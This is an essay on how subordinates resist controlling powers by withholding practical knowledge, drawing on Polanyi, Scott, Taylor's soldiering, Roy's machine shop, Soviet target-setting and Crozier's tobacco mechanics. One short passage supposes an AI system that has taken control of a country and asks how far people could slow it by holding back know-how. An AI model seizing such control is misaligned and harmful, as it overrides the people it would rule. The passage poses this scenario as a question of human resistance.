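# Withholding practical knowledge as resistance to a controlling power

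## Why practical knowledge gives subordinates power

People who work under someone else's direction can resist by withholding practical knowledge. They often know things about the job that those in charge need and do not know, and they can keep some of that knowledge back by staying silent, working slowly or following instructions to the letter. Factory workers have done this to employers, and people in occupied countries have done it to foreign armies. This resistance is possible because written instructions almost never cover a whole job.

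A loom manual, for example, can list the settings for a given cloth, but each new batch of yarn handles differently, and every loom has peculiarities from its design, use and past repairs. A weaver who only applied the listed settings would probably make poor cloth. One who knows the loom corrects for the yarn as she works, mostly without thinking about it, and those corrections are not in the manual.

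### What written rules leave out

Practical knowledge means knowing how to do a particular job in a particular place, and people learn it mostly by doing the job. A weaver could explain some of hers if asked, such as that one loom pulls to the left or that a certain yarn needs less tension. The part she could not fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the example of a cyclist, who knows how to keep her balance but cannot say how she does it, and who can ride well even if her theory of it is wrong. On Polanyi's account, a skilled person attends to the performance as a whole and relies on the small acts that make it up without focusing on them. Focusing on them disrupts the performance, as when a batter looks at the bat instead of the ball and spoils the stroke. A skilled person therefore has no list of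 steps that she could hand over on request.

An employer can identify some of the elementary acts in a skill without the worker's explanation by using motion studies, in which an observer breaks the worker's movements into elements. Polanyi accepted that these studies can help with training, but held that they are always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every fragment still has to find the knack of putting them together. Teaching passes on a skill only because the pupil works out something that the teacher could not tell him. This helps workers who want to withhold what they know, because a supervisor who hears "I can't explain it, I just do it" cannot easily tell whether the worker is refusing or telling the truth.

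In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the source of the loom example, the political scientist and anthropologist James Scott used the Greek word metis for practical knowledge that adapts to changing local conditions, as opposed to general rules. Scott gives the example of the harbour pilot. A ship's captain knows navigation in general, but typically hands control to a local pilot when approaching a major port, because the pilot knows that harbour's currents, sandbars, unmarked reefs and traffic. Much of this knowledge would be useless in the next port. General rules, however, can fit local conditions poorly. A farmer's almanac may tell New Englanders to plant maize after 20 May, but a date that suits the valleys will not suit the hills, and a publisher who fears causing a crop failure will tend to print a late date, which wastes growing time.

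Longer rulebooks help only so far, because someone still has to judge which rule fits the case and when to drop the rules and improvise. Scott takes this point from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who described the rules of a craft as abridgements of the activity. Large groups of people working together also rely on informal understandings to coordinate their tasks, and Scott thinks no handbook could capture these. He concludes that every formal scheme of organisation depends on informal practices that it can neither create nor maintain.

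Practical knowledge gives subordinates much more power in some jobs than in others. Scott puts a team that caps burning oil wells near one end of the range and a minor clerk who repeats the same steps near the other, and the clerk has little to withhold. Close observation can also bring tacit knowledge into the open. Scott retells a story from medical training about a physician who diagnosed early syphilis with remarkable success but could not say how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks, and the three of them worked out that he was reacting to a slight tremor of the eyes, which any doctor could then look for.

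The controlling power (whoever directs the work and takes its results) can also change the setting until the old knowledge no longer applies. The Ethiopian military government did this when it forced farmers to move into planned villages. A typical cultivator in the Tigray region had planted some fifteen crops a season and knew how to fit each one to the rainfall and soils of his own plots. In a distant settlement with a different ecology, he could use almost none of this knowledge and depended on the authorities for food. The policy contributed to famine, but it did take away a source of the farmers' independence. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, argues more generally that the planners in Scott's work reshape society to make it easier to know, and that they often learn much of what they need.

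### How far rulers depend on the ruled

The idea that rulers need the people they rule is much older than studies of shop floors. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French jurist Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that his subjects lend him the others he uses to watch and strike them. La Boétie thought they could bring the tyrant down without attacking him, because he would fall like a statue without its base if they stopped supporting him.

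Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned this into a theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers draw power from several sources, including authority, material resources, the ability to punish, and people's skills and knowledge, and that each depends on the obedience of many people. A government needs administrators and technicians who know how to do particular things, and it is weaker if they refuse to do them. Sharp was mainly interested in open, organised campaigns, but his catalogue of 198 methods includes slow work and working to rule.

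Both arguments are most convincing when everyone refuses at once. A single technician is in a weaker position, because the ruler needs someone with her skill, not necessarily her. How much she can achieve depends on how quickly and how well the controlling power can get the same work done without her, and on whether she can refuse without being punished. Scott's earlier research is more useful on the question of punishment.

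### Everyday resistance in Sedaka

Scott lived from 1978 to 1980 in a Malay rice-growing village that he called Sedaka. He described it in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), which introduced his term "everyday resistance" for quiet, deniable acts that avoid open confrontation. *Scott's social imagination* (2010) traces his later idea of metis partly to the respect for peasant knowledge he acquired in Malaysia. In *Seeing Like a State*, he noted that the older cultivators in the village where he worked each knew about eighty varieties of rice by name and properties.

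In *The Journal of Resistance Studies' Interview with James C Scott* (Vinthagen, 2020), Scott recalled the small daily struggles of villagers who did not rebel. They tried to stop machines from taking over the harvest, shamed the rich, stole small amounts from them and paid as little of the Islamic tithe as they could.

Scott's most fully developed example is the tithe, which he describes in his 1989 essay *Everyday Forms of Resistance*. Villagers had once given it locally and by choice. From 1960 the provincial authorities ran it centrally, required farmers to register their acreage and yields, and demanded a tenth of the harvest. Some farmers never registered their land. Others declared too little of it, and some then delivered less rice than they owed even on the land they had declared. They handed over rice that was damp or sprouting, or that they had mixed with straw and stones. In a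 local sample that Scott thought probably representative, the state received on average less than a fifth of what the law required, or under 2 percent of the crop. Nobody rioted or petitioned, and an outsider would have had to compare real yields with tithe receipts to notice the resistance.

The authorities could have collected more by prosecuting thousands of cases and hiring more inspectors. In the essay, Scott attributes their restraint to the ruling party's competition for Muslim votes and its wish not to alienate its rural allies. In the interview, however, he called the elections fake and remembered that nobody imagined the ruling party could lose. The two accounts are compatible, since a party that expects to win may still dislike losing support, but they leave some doubt about how much the farmers' success depended on their own cunning and how much on a government that had reasons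 not to enforce payment.

### Which acts withhold knowledge

Scott's 1989 essay lists many forms of everyday resistance, including foot-dragging, false compliance, feigned ignorance, desertion, pilfering, smuggling, poaching, arson, sabotage and even murder. Only some of these withhold knowledge. People who feign ignorance hide what they know how to do. People who comply falsely go through the motions but leave out whatever would make the work succeed. Foot-dragging, which means working more slowly than one could while appearing to comply, withholds effort as well as knowledge, since it works only as long as the overseer does not know how fast the job can go.

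Theft and arson are different forms of resistance because they take or destroy goods and do not depend on the owner's ignorance of how to do the work. Deserters and runaways take their knowledge with them, but they also withdraw the rest of their labour, and their absence is noticed at the next roll call.

People who stay at their posts can withhold practical knowledge in several ways. The simplest is to say nothing. A mechanic may hear a bearing begin to fail and not mention it, or keep to herself a quicker method she has worked out, and nobody can point to anything she did. Working slowly cuts output at once, but it usually requires colleagues to cooperate, since one fast worker would reveal the true pace. Scott observes that even a slave who shirked depended on the silence of other slaves. Subordinates can also obey literally, doing exactly what the rules require and nothing more. *Seeing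 Like a State* gives the example of Paris taxi drivers, who have at times brought the centre of the city to a standstill by following every article of the traffic code.

Misleading information is the riskiest of the four, because a false statement leaves a record that someone may check. Scott's 1989 essay describes it on a national scale in Hungary after the Second World War, when the state forced peasants to deliver crops at fixed prices. Whenever land passed to a new owner or a cooperative, a little of it went unrecorded, and by 1954 an estimated 1.3 million acres were missing from the records. Villagers forged birth certificates so that more of them would qualify for the lower quotas given to people over 65. Local officials helped, since a lower quota was easier for them to fill.

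The Hungarian peasants mostly hid facts about how much land, how many people and how many pigs they had. They could have stated these facts in a sentence, and a determined surveyor could in principle have discovered them, though the Hungarian state never recovered the missing acres. Practical knowledge is harder to extract. An inspector can measure every field and still not know how to farm them, and he cannot easily prove that the farmer could have farmed them better.

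Unlike people who withhold knowledge, strikers stop work together and openly, usually state demands, and withdraw all their labour, including their know-how. The employer sees at once who has stopped and why, and can bargain with them, dismiss them or look for replacements. People who withhold knowledge stay on the job, draw their pay and deny that anything is going on. Scott draws similar contrasts between squatters who drift onto an estate at night and crowds who occupy it by day, and between deserters who slip away and mutineers who turn on their officers. Both groups in each pair may want the same thing. He suggests that the choice between quiet and open resistance often depends on a sensible judgment of how much people would suffer for open defiance. But people who never admit to resisting cannot easily negotiate, and Scott grants that they leave the dominant side in control of what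 happens in public.

Deniability protects people only from a power that needs proof or is unwilling to punish everyone. By 1929–30 Soviet peasants were hiding grain, selling it privately or destroying it, and state purchases had stalled. The government responded with full collectivisation, deportations and executions. These measures and the famine that followed killed ten million people, by what Scott calls a conservative estimate. When the novelist Sholokhov complained of the brutality, Stalin replied that the grain growers had been waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. Production was ruined, but the state controlled a larger share of what remained.

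### Resistance or self-interest

Many readers have doubted that this behaviour counts as resistance, because it also benefits the people who do it. A farmer who delivers wet rice keeps the dry rice for himself, and a worker who goes slow has an easier day. Scott associates this objection with the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Eugene Genovese, among others. He presents them as arguing that such acts are unorganised and opportunistic, change nothing fundamental, and are a way of living with the system.

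He replies that motives are nearly always mixed. Class conflict is mostly about who gets the grain, the work and the rent, so any successful resistance will leave somebody better off, and that cannot disqualify it. He also has evidence that the Malay farmers were not simply greedy. Most of those who cheated the official tithe still gave rice voluntarily to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest labourers. They objected to how the state took the grain and to where it went, since not one sack had come back to the village for the poor. He also argues that small acts can add up. He credits peasant evasion with much of the pressure behind the Chinese farm reforms of 1978, although he concedes that seeing those reforms as a rational decision from the centre is not exactly wrong.

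The reply does not settle everything, because Scott's own definition requires resisters to intend to reduce or refuse a claim on them, and he admits that evidence of intention is scarce among people with good reason to hide it. He is willing to infer intention where the pattern is long established, the local culture approves of it and open protest is too dangerous. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a later assessment, reads him as holding that principled motives do not matter much, and lists the difference between resistance and mere survival strategies among the questions that still need research.

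When a factory runs at half speed, the controlling power immediately loses the same output whether the workers are patriots or merely tired. Their motive probably matters more for what happens next. An employer can use a bonus or a better piece rate to persuade people who go slow for their own comfort to work faster, but people who think the whole arrangement unjust may take the bonus and keep holding back. Motive also matters to historians, because low output can come from hunger, bad tools or poor management, and workers who withhold successfully make their low output look like the result of one of these.

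### A controlling power that is not human

An AI system that had taken control of a country or an economy might depend on the people it ruled, as La Boétie's tyrant did. It could need them to run electricity grids, keep factories working and carry out repairs. They would have practical knowledge that it lacked, and could withhold some of it by the same four means. How far could they slow the system, or stop it, before it learned to do without them?

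## Machinists and Soviet factory managers who hid how much they could produce

Machinists in American factories hid from their employers how fast they could work, and Soviet factory managers hid from state planners how much their plants could produce. Both groups expected that if they showed what they could do even once, their superiors would demand as much from then on, for little or no extra pay. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

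### Why machinists worked slowly

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who had started out on the shop floor, described deliberately slow work in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). He used the American word for it, "soldiering", and thought it almost universal in industry. He attributed some of it to a natural liking for ease. He once timed a labourer who walked to and from work at three or four miles an hour but slowed to one mile an hour when wheeling back an empty barrow. But he thought most soldiering was a deliberate attempt to keep employers from knowing how fast the work could be done. He wrote that competent men spent a good part of their time studying how slowly they could work and still convince the boss they were working at a good pace.

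Piece work, which pays a worker for each item he finishes, gave machinists a sound reason to hide how much they could produce. Taylor observed that employers usually had a fixed idea of what each class of worker ought to earn in a day. Suppose a machinist makes 50 pieces a day at 10 cents each, earning $5, and his employer thinks that is about right. If he shows that he can make 100, he will earn $10 a day for a while. Then the employer will decide that the job is easier than he had thought and cut the rate to 5 cents. The machinist now has to make 100 pieces to earn $5, and if he goes back to his old pace he earns $2.50.

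A fast worker earned more until the employer cut the piece rate, but others doing the same job only lost money from the cut. Older workers therefore taught newcomers the accepted pace and put pressure on anyone who wanted to set a record. Employers were often almost certain that the men could work faster, but they rarely insisted on it without a record of somebody having done so, and they had no such record as long as everyone kept to the accepted pace.

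Taylor did not dispute workers' concerns about rate cuts, but he thought many were wrong to believe that faster work would throw other men out of a job. He argued that cheaper goods sell in larger quantities, as shoes had done once machines made them.

### The fight at Midvale

Taylor had seen how soldiering worked at the Midvale Steel Company, whose machine shop he joined in 1878. By his account, the workmen really ran the shop. They had agreed on a pace for every machine that came to about a third of a good day's work, told each new man how much to make, and drove him out if he made more. Taylor knew about the arrangement because he had run a lathe there himself before the company promoted him to gang boss. The men offered to get on well with him if he left their rates alone.

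Taylor refused, and used every means he could think of to raise output. He dismissed some men, lowered the wages of others and cut piece rates. He also hired unskilled men and taught them the work himself, in return for a promise to do a fair day's work once they had learned it. The other machinists put so much pressure on these recruits, inside and outside the works, that they slowed down or left. Machines then began to break, apparently by accident, and the men blamed Taylor for overstraining the machines. He thought the owners took his word over the machinists' because he did not come from a working-class family. The owners let him charge each operator part of the cost of repairs, which soon stopped the breakages.

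After about three years, output had risen considerably and had doubled on many machines. If the old pace was a third of a good day's work, even doubled output left a third of the capacity unused. Midvale could replace the men's skill because it had recruits and a foreman who could train them, but each recruit still had to work among people who enforced the old pace. Taylor found the struggle miserable. When workmen who were his friends asked whether they should produce more, he admitted that in their place he would resist just as they did, because producing more would only mean harder work for the same wages.

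### Time study

Taylor decided the main obstacle was that management did not know what a proper day's work was. As foreman, he reckoned that his men together had ten times his knowledge and skill. He persuaded the company's president to pay for a study of how long various kinds of work should take, and the study grew into the system he later sold to other firms.

In a time study, an observer with a stopwatch times each element of a job, looks for wasted movements and poor tools, and works out how long the job takes when someone does it well. Under Taylor's system, managers kept the results in a planning room, where the records for an ordinary machine shop filled thousands of pages. They gave each worker written instructions a day ahead, stating what to do, how to do it and how long it should take. A worker who met the standard earned 30 to 100 percent more than his ordinary wage. Taylor said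 openly that managers were to gather the workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules and formulas, so that the firm would no longer depend on what the workmen chose to reveal.

Taylor's best-known example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where a gang of about 75 men loaded pig iron onto railway cars. Each man loaded about 12.5 tons a day, and Taylor calculated that a first-class man could load 47. He picked out a labourer whom he called Schmidt and had a supervisor stand over him with a watch, telling him when to lift and when to rest. Schmidt loaded 47.5 tons and received $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. His daily pay rose by 60 percent, but his pay per ton fell from about 9 cents to about 4. Piece workers who soldiered, or deliberately worked slowly, were trying to avoid having to produce much more at a lower rate.

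Management needed ways to learn about skilled work without relying on the people who did it. In one machine shop, Taylor's team used specially made slide rules to calculate the pulling power and proper cutting speeds of a machine that a first-class mechanic had run for ten or twelve years. In a factory that made steel balls for bicycles, the foreman checked inspectors by slipping in batches with a known number of defective balls. He could find out whether an inspector had missed a tiny crack without understanding how a good inspector spotted one. By the end of the reorganisation, 35 women were doing the work of about 120, with greater accuracy, and Taylor conceded that he had laid off many of the most intelligent and hardest-working.

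Most of these figures come from Taylor, who was promoting his own system. In 1974 the historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared his pig-iron story with other records and concluded that he had embellished it heavily. Taylor also boasted in 1911 that men working under his system had never gone on strike. That August, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out over a stopwatch study, and Congress later barred the army from spending money on such studies in its arsenals.

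Even a careful time study can also underestimate how much a worker can produce, because a worker who will be held to the resulting rate has every reason to work slowly and add needless movements while being timed. An employer can time outsiders instead, but they have to learn the job first. Polanyi's objection applies too, since a list of timed movements leaves out the knack of combining them.

### Donald Roy's ten months of records

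More than thirty years after Taylor's book, soldiering was still widespread in a shop that had its own time-study men. Donald Roy, a student at the University of Chicago, worked there as a drill operator for eleven months in 1944 and 1945 to pay for his studies. He described the experience in *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), the French translation of an article first published in 1952. He told neither the managers nor the other workers about his research. He wrote his notes from memory after each shift, but he could record his output openly because operators had to keep track of it anyway.

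The company set a price for each piece and guaranteed every operator 85 cents an hour. An operator whose pieces were worth more than that received the extra, and the men called reaching 85 cents "making out". Between November 1944 and August 1945, Roy worked 1,350.9 hours on piece work and made out in about half of them. His hourly earnings formed two separate clusters, whereas steady effort on jobs of varying difficulty should have produced a single cluster around a middle value.

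| Value of Roy's output per hour | Hours | Share of piecework hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 85 cents | 681.5 | 50.4% |
| of which 35 to 54 cents | 294.6 | 21.8% |
| 85 cents or more | 669.4 | 49.6% |
| of which $1.25 to $1.34 | 496.3 | 36.7% |
| of which above $1.34 | 1.5 | 0.1% |

The higher cluster came from what Roy called quota restriction. On jobs with a generous price, which the men called gravy, they worked up to an agreed maximum and stopped. The lower cluster came from goldbricking, army slang for shirking. On jobs with a poor price, which they called stinkers, the men gave up on making out, took the guaranteed 85 cents and worked slowly.

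Roy gave an example of how a 5-cent difference in what an operator could earn per hour on two jobs might lead to a 75-cent difference in his output. The operator finds he can earn $1.00 an hour on one job and 95 cents on the other. He thinks the first job is worth the trouble and pushes himself to $1.25. He loses interest in the second and lets his output fall to 50 cents' worth an hour, since he will be paid 85 cents regardless.

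Roy's improvement is strong evidence that the upper limit was deliberate. He made out in 28 percent of his piecework hours in his first four months and 66 percent in the next six. With his skill growing that quickly, he should have started to exceed his old maximum. Yet in both periods, when he made out, he most often earned between $1.25 and $1.34 an hour, and in ten months he recorded only an hour and a half above that range.

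The men stopped there because they expected the company to retime any job that paid more. The blog post *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (2012) quotes the management writer Roger Martin, who explains that the timing department would cut the price, often sharply, once output passed a value of about $1.34 an hour. The men had also worked out how little they could produce, since anyone who made less than about 35 to 54 cents' worth an hour risked dismissal for incompetence.

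Martin reports Roy's estimate that the two practices together held the shop to roughly half of its potential output. That is plausible for a shop where men reached their quota early and then loafed, sometimes for hours. But nobody could measure the lost output directly, so Roy had to judge how fast the men could have worked. He could judge this well on his own drill, but for the rest of the shop he relied on what he saw and heard. He did often note the output of the man who ran his drill on the day shift, and found it much like his own.

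Wartime conditions probably made restriction easier. Workers could not readily change jobs and their unions had promised not to strike, but in exchange they had secure jobs and higher wages. Because the company could not easily dismiss them, and they could not leave or strike, they had good reason to resist by working slowly. The practice continued after the war. The sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job in the same company in 1974 and found that operators still kept to a ceiling. He thought making out had become a game that absorbed the workers and helped reconcile them to the company, so the behaviour that reduced output may also have reduced open conflict.

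Elton Mayo, whose team had earlier studied wirers at Western Electric, thought workers restricted output because they did not understand management's economic reasoning. Roy's figures make this hard to believe of his shop. The men there knew which jobs paid, how much they could produce before the price fell, and how little they could do without being fired.

Some workers limited their output openly. In 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a union at the Wisconsin Motor Corporation in Milwaukee that had fined members for exceeding its production quota. Management knew about the quota because the company and the union had bargained over it from time to time. The company also knew that its employees could produce more, but it did not get the extra output because the union could punish members who exceeded the quota.

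### Soviet managers and their targets

The manager of a Soviet factory gave orders to thousands of people but answered to the state, which set his enterprise an output target and paid a bonus for meeting it. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry and reported in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) that managers tried to keep a hidden reserve, which they called a safety factor. They understated what their equipment could produce and asked for more materials and labour than they needed. The reserve protected them from higher targets and from late deliveries and breakdowns, which were common.

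The planners knew about this and tried to get around it. They could send experts to assess what a factory was capable of, but this was expensive and led to bickering about standards. They could set a target higher than the manager said he could reach, but if they guessed too high, the factory would miss it and other factories that needed its products would run short. The planners also based each year's target on the previous year's result. The manager could not dispute a figure he had just achieved, but this method also gave him a reason not to produce too much.

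According to Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), planners could not abolish targets and simply pay managers for whatever they produced, because they had to coordinate factories that supplied one another. For that they needed honest forecasts of roughly how much each factory would make, as well as high output. Too little of an intermediate product could be disastrous, while an unexpected surplus was practically worthless.

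### A bonus that rewards an honest forecast

Martin Weitzman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was analysing a bonus scheme that the Soviet government had introduced in 1971. The planners first proposed a target T and a basic bonus fund B. The manager then chose his own target M, which could be higher or lower, and the factory went on to produce an output Y. The bonus was:

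- B + b(M − T) + a(Y − M), if output reached the manager's target
- B + b(M − T) − c(M − Y), if output fell short of it

The coefficient b rewarded a more ambitious target, the coefficient a rewarded output above that target, and the coefficient c penalised a shortfall. The scheme worked only if a was smaller than b, and b smaller than c. The official standards required a to be at least 30 percent below b, and c to be at least 30 percent above b.

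Suppose the planners propose a target of 100, and the manager knows his factory can make 120. Let a be 0.2, b be 0.4 and c be 0.6. If he produces all 120 units, his bonus on top of the basic fund depends on what he declares.

| Target he declares | For raising the target | For extra output or shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 110 | 4 | +2 | 6 |
| 120 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 130 | 12 | −6 | 6 |

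The manager does best by truthfully declaring how much he can produce. Each unit he produces beyond what he declared earns him 0.2 instead of 0.4. Each unit he declares but fails to produce loses him 0.2, because he earns 0.4 for declaring it and then loses 0.6 for the shortfall.

Managers can rarely be certain of their output, but the scheme still gives them a clear best target. Raising the declared target by one unit gains b − a if output turns out high enough and loses c − b if it does not. The manager should keep raising it until the expected gain and loss are equal, which happens when his chance of meeting the target is (c − b)/(c − a). With the coefficients in the example, this is one half, so he declares a target he is as likely to meet as to miss. If the planners raised c to 1.0, he would choose a more cautious target, with a 75 percent chance of success. Planners could therefore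 set c according to how reliable they wanted the forecasts to be. Weitzman suggested a high penalty for basic materials, because a shortage of those disrupts every later stage of production.

### Why the motive to hide came back

Weitzman assumed for simplicity that the manager cared only about the current period, and he acknowledged that the scheme did not fully solve the problem of later targets. Weitzman (1980) returned to that problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, where the manager weighs the rewards of a good result now against the more ambitious targets that will follow. A similar trade-off appears in a recent bargaining model of workers whose data trains AI.

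The example has to include the manager's effort to show how this works. Suppose the factory can make 100 units without strain, and each unit beyond that takes extra effort that the manager counts as equal to losing 0.3 of bonus. If he considers only one year, he should still declare and produce 120, because he gains 8 in bonus for effort he values at 6, a net gain of 2.

Now suppose that he will stay for two years, and that the planners will set the second year's target at whatever he produces in the first. If he produces 120 in the first year, he gains 2. In the second year his target is 120, so he has to repeat the extra effort, which he counts as a loss of 6, and he earns no bonus beyond the basic fund. Dropping back to 100 would be worse, because he would lose 8 in bonus. Over the two years he ends up 4 behind a manager who never produced more than 100. If he instead produces 100 in the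 first year and 120 in the second, he ends up 2 ahead.

If he stays longer, the scheme still pays him 8 for the increase only once, whenever he makes it, but he loses 6 to the extra trouble in every year that output stays high. He therefore does best to wait until his last year. A manager who expects promotion can produce an impressive result and leave the higher target to his successor, whereas one who does not know when he will leave has reason to keep waiting. He can do so without lying, by declaring a target of 100 and producing exactly 100, which gives the planners an accurate forecast of his output but no information about his capacity.

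Planners cannot easily avoid the problem by raising targets more gradually. Let k be the share of the gap between output and target that they add to the next year's target, and let r be the manager's yearly discount rate on future bonuses. If a manager expects to stay indefinitely, one more unit of output earns him b now but raises his later targets, which reduces his later bonuses. The unit's net value to him is b × r/(r + k). With b at 0.4 and r at 10 percent, adding the whole gap reduces that value from 0.4 to less than 0.04. The planner could add no more than about 3 percent of the gap a year if the unit is to stay worth more to the manager than the effort it takes, valued at 0.3.

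The Soviet reform tried to address this by fixing the targets and coefficients for each year at the start of a five-year plan. If managers had been sure the targets would stay fixed, the reform would have worked well until the plan neared its end. In the example, a manager with a fixed target of 100 would produce 120 every year and come out 10 ahead over five years. But the instructions allowed planners to reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes when bonuses differed too much between enterprises. When Weitzman wrote, there were reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the new scheme and that officials were unsure how strictly to apply it. He called the scheme a clever innovation but said its practical value remained to be seen.

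American employers had the same trouble making a believable promise. Taylor thought that good records and individual raises could largely end soldiering among men on day wages, but only if the men were thoroughly convinced that their employer would never introduce piece work. Wherever piece work looked practicable, he added, convincing them was next to impossible. When workers decide whether to reveal how fast a job can go, they know their employer will always be tempted to use the information.

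### How much stayed hidden

Taylor's estimate implies that the men at Midvale withheld about two thirds of what they could produce, and Roy's estimate implies that his shop lost about half. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for Soviet industry. Berliner's informants could describe how they hid capacity but could not know how much factories across the country were hiding. Late deliveries and poor equipment also reduced Soviet factories' output.

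Some economists doubt that the ratchet reduced Soviet output in the way most accounts assume. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues questioned the conventional view that a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it will produce less than he can. A large fixed bonus gives him a strong reason to reach the target even if a higher one will follow. The effect is also hard to measure in modern firms. *The Ratchet Effect*, which examined senior managers using yearly surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that the tests in earlier research could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.

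Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty, because researchers know what each participant can do. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in a labour market without competition. The effects almost disappeared when they introduced competition, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. This makes sense. If firms compete for workers, someone who has shown great ability can move to another employer when his own tries to cut his pay. If workers compete for jobs, someone who hides his ability may lose his place to a person who does not.

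Roy's fellow machinists faced little competition for their jobs because the union protected them, and other employers could not easily hire them away because wartime rules made it hard to leave. A Soviet manager could lose his post to a rival, but he had no employer to go to other than the state.

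## Maintenance workers in the French state tobacco factories

Unlike the American machinists and Soviet managers, who hid how much they could produce, maintenance workers in the French state tobacco factories hid how to repair the machines. This gave them power over everyone whose work depended on the machines. The sociologist Michel Crozier studied them in the 1950s and described them in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, published in French in 1963 and translated into Portuguese as *O Fenômeno Burocrático*. He called their employer only the Industrial Monopoly, but *Michel Crozier's Long March*, an account of how he came to write the book, identifies it as Seita, the public tobacco monopoly.

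Crozier's team visited about two thirds of the monopoly's thirty factories and studied three in the Paris region closely. At those three, they interviewed 129 production workers, half of the maintenance workers and all the workshop supervisors, then discussed the results with each group.

### Rules for almost everything

A typical factory employed 350 to 400 people. Most production workers were women who ran semi-automatic machines, and many were war widows or orphans, for whom the state reserved jobs. The head office in Paris negotiated output norms with the unions and applied them in every factory. Workers lost pay below 85 percent of the norm and earned a bonus above 100 percent. They almost always produced exactly 100 percent, much as the men in Roy's machine shop stopped at their quota.

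A seniority code determined who did which job. When a post fell vacant, the longest-serving volunteer got it, and if nobody volunteered, the newest worker had to take it. The code also covered temporary moves, such as when a machine was out of order. A factory director could not hire, dismiss or promote anyone, or choose who worked where. His supervisors recorded output and materials and reassigned workers as the code required.

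Because superiors had so little discretion, their subordinates had little to hope or fear from them. Production workers got on well with their supervisors but did not take them very seriously, and almost half said supervisors were not important to running the workshop.

### Why breakdowns mattered so much

Machines broke down unusually often, partly because the raw material varied and the machines needed constant adjustment. The rules did not determine when a breakdown would happen or how long the repair would take, but they specified in detail what happened to the operators afterwards. According to Crozier, operators had to work harder to make up the lost output if a stoppage lasted more than an hour and a half. If it lasted longer still, they might have to do unpopular odd jobs at lower pay, or change posts under the seniority code, which could break up a team and start a quarrel over status.

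Only the maintenance workers, whom the operators called mechanics, could shorten a stoppage. Each workshop had about a dozen, and in most workshops each had sole charge of three machines. They had passed a difficult entrance examination and answered to the factory's technical engineer, so the workshop supervisor could not give them orders. He also knew too little about the machines to challenge them, so if a mechanic told him that a repair would take all morning, he had to accept it.

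Crozier noted that comparable factories elsewhere in France and abroad handled breakdowns much better. He also had the impression from his visits abroad that the monopoly's workers were individually productive, but that its machines ran less of the time than similar machines elsewhere. He gave no figure for the loss, some of which came from old premises and slow reassignments.

### Keeping repairs secret

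In his chapter on power and uncertainty, Crozier describes how the mechanics protected their position. They did not explain repairs to operators or supervisors, and they treated an operator's attempt to adjust her own machine as a serious offence. They ignored the blueprints and maintenance instructions, and made them disappear from the factories. Each machine ran on individual settings that only the mechanics knew, and they taught these to new colleagues on the job.

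The mechanics may have had innocent reasons for some of this. Machines that have aged differently and process uneven tobacco probably need individual settings, just as looms do, so a mechanic could honestly have found the manual useless. But he would not have needed to get rid of it or stop an operator from learning a simple adjustment. The mechanics could have put much of what they knew into words, since they taught it to one another, though the rest was tacit.

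Operators had reason to stay on good terms with a mechanic as long as he could decide how promptly to come and how much effort to put into a repair. The mechanics therefore did not need to sabotage the machines or refuse to work, and Crozier does not accuse them of either.

### Resentment on the shop floor

Officially, production workers and mechanics had no authority over each other, but in practice the mechanics behaved like superiors. One operator told the interviewers: "We depend on them, they are the ones in charge." Almost half of the mechanics said they often gave operators advice, and many described the operators as careless.

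In the workshops where breakdowns mattered most, only 33 percent of production workers said the mechanics repaired a stopped machine as fast as they could. Another 55 percent said it depended on the mechanic, and 12 percent said the mechanics did not do what they should. Yet three quarters said they got on well with their own mechanic. The women who operated the machines dealt with the mechanic directly. They criticised the mechanics' efforts less than did the workers who loaded the machines or collected the finished product, but complained more about the maintenance service as a whole. Crozier concluded that the operators were holding back, because it was harder to criticise a man they needed every day than to criticise the service.

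Supervisors and mechanics were openly hostile to each other. Forty-six percent of the mechanics questioned the supervisors' competence. A third of the supervisors questioned the mechanics' competence, and another 29 percent refused to answer. Supervisors could do little about the problem that worried their workers most. Fewer than half of the supervisors said they would join the monopoly again, compared with about three quarters of the other two groups.

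The mechanics also showed Crozier how well they could act together. They led many of the union branches. When his team spent its first two weeks at one factory mainly with production workers, the mechanics felt slighted and boycotted the study. They cooperated only after the interviews had gone well at a second factory, where the researchers had explained their plans to the mechanics beforehand. Later, in a group discussion, seven mechanics backed the official line of their trade, even though most had expressed milder views in their individual interviews and knew that the researchers had those answers.

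Even so, the mechanics' power was insecure because nobody had formally granted it to them. When the interviewers asked which job mattered most to running the factory, only 2 percent of production workers named the mechanics. But production workers did not challenge them, because both groups wanted to protect their privileges from management and believed they had to stand together. Occasionally a few mechanics threatened to form a separate union, which alarmed the production workers.

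### Power over uncertainty

From this and a study of a Paris accounting office, Crozier concluded that people in an organisation have power over others to the extent that their own behaviour is unpredictable and they control a source of uncertainty that matters to the common task. They therefore try to make themselves indispensable and keep their methods secret. Rules shift this power without abolishing it. Because the monopoly's rules settled nearly everything else, whoever controlled the breakdowns became very important. People who resented depending on the mechanics then demanded more impersonal rules, which again left power with whoever controlled what the rules didn't cover.

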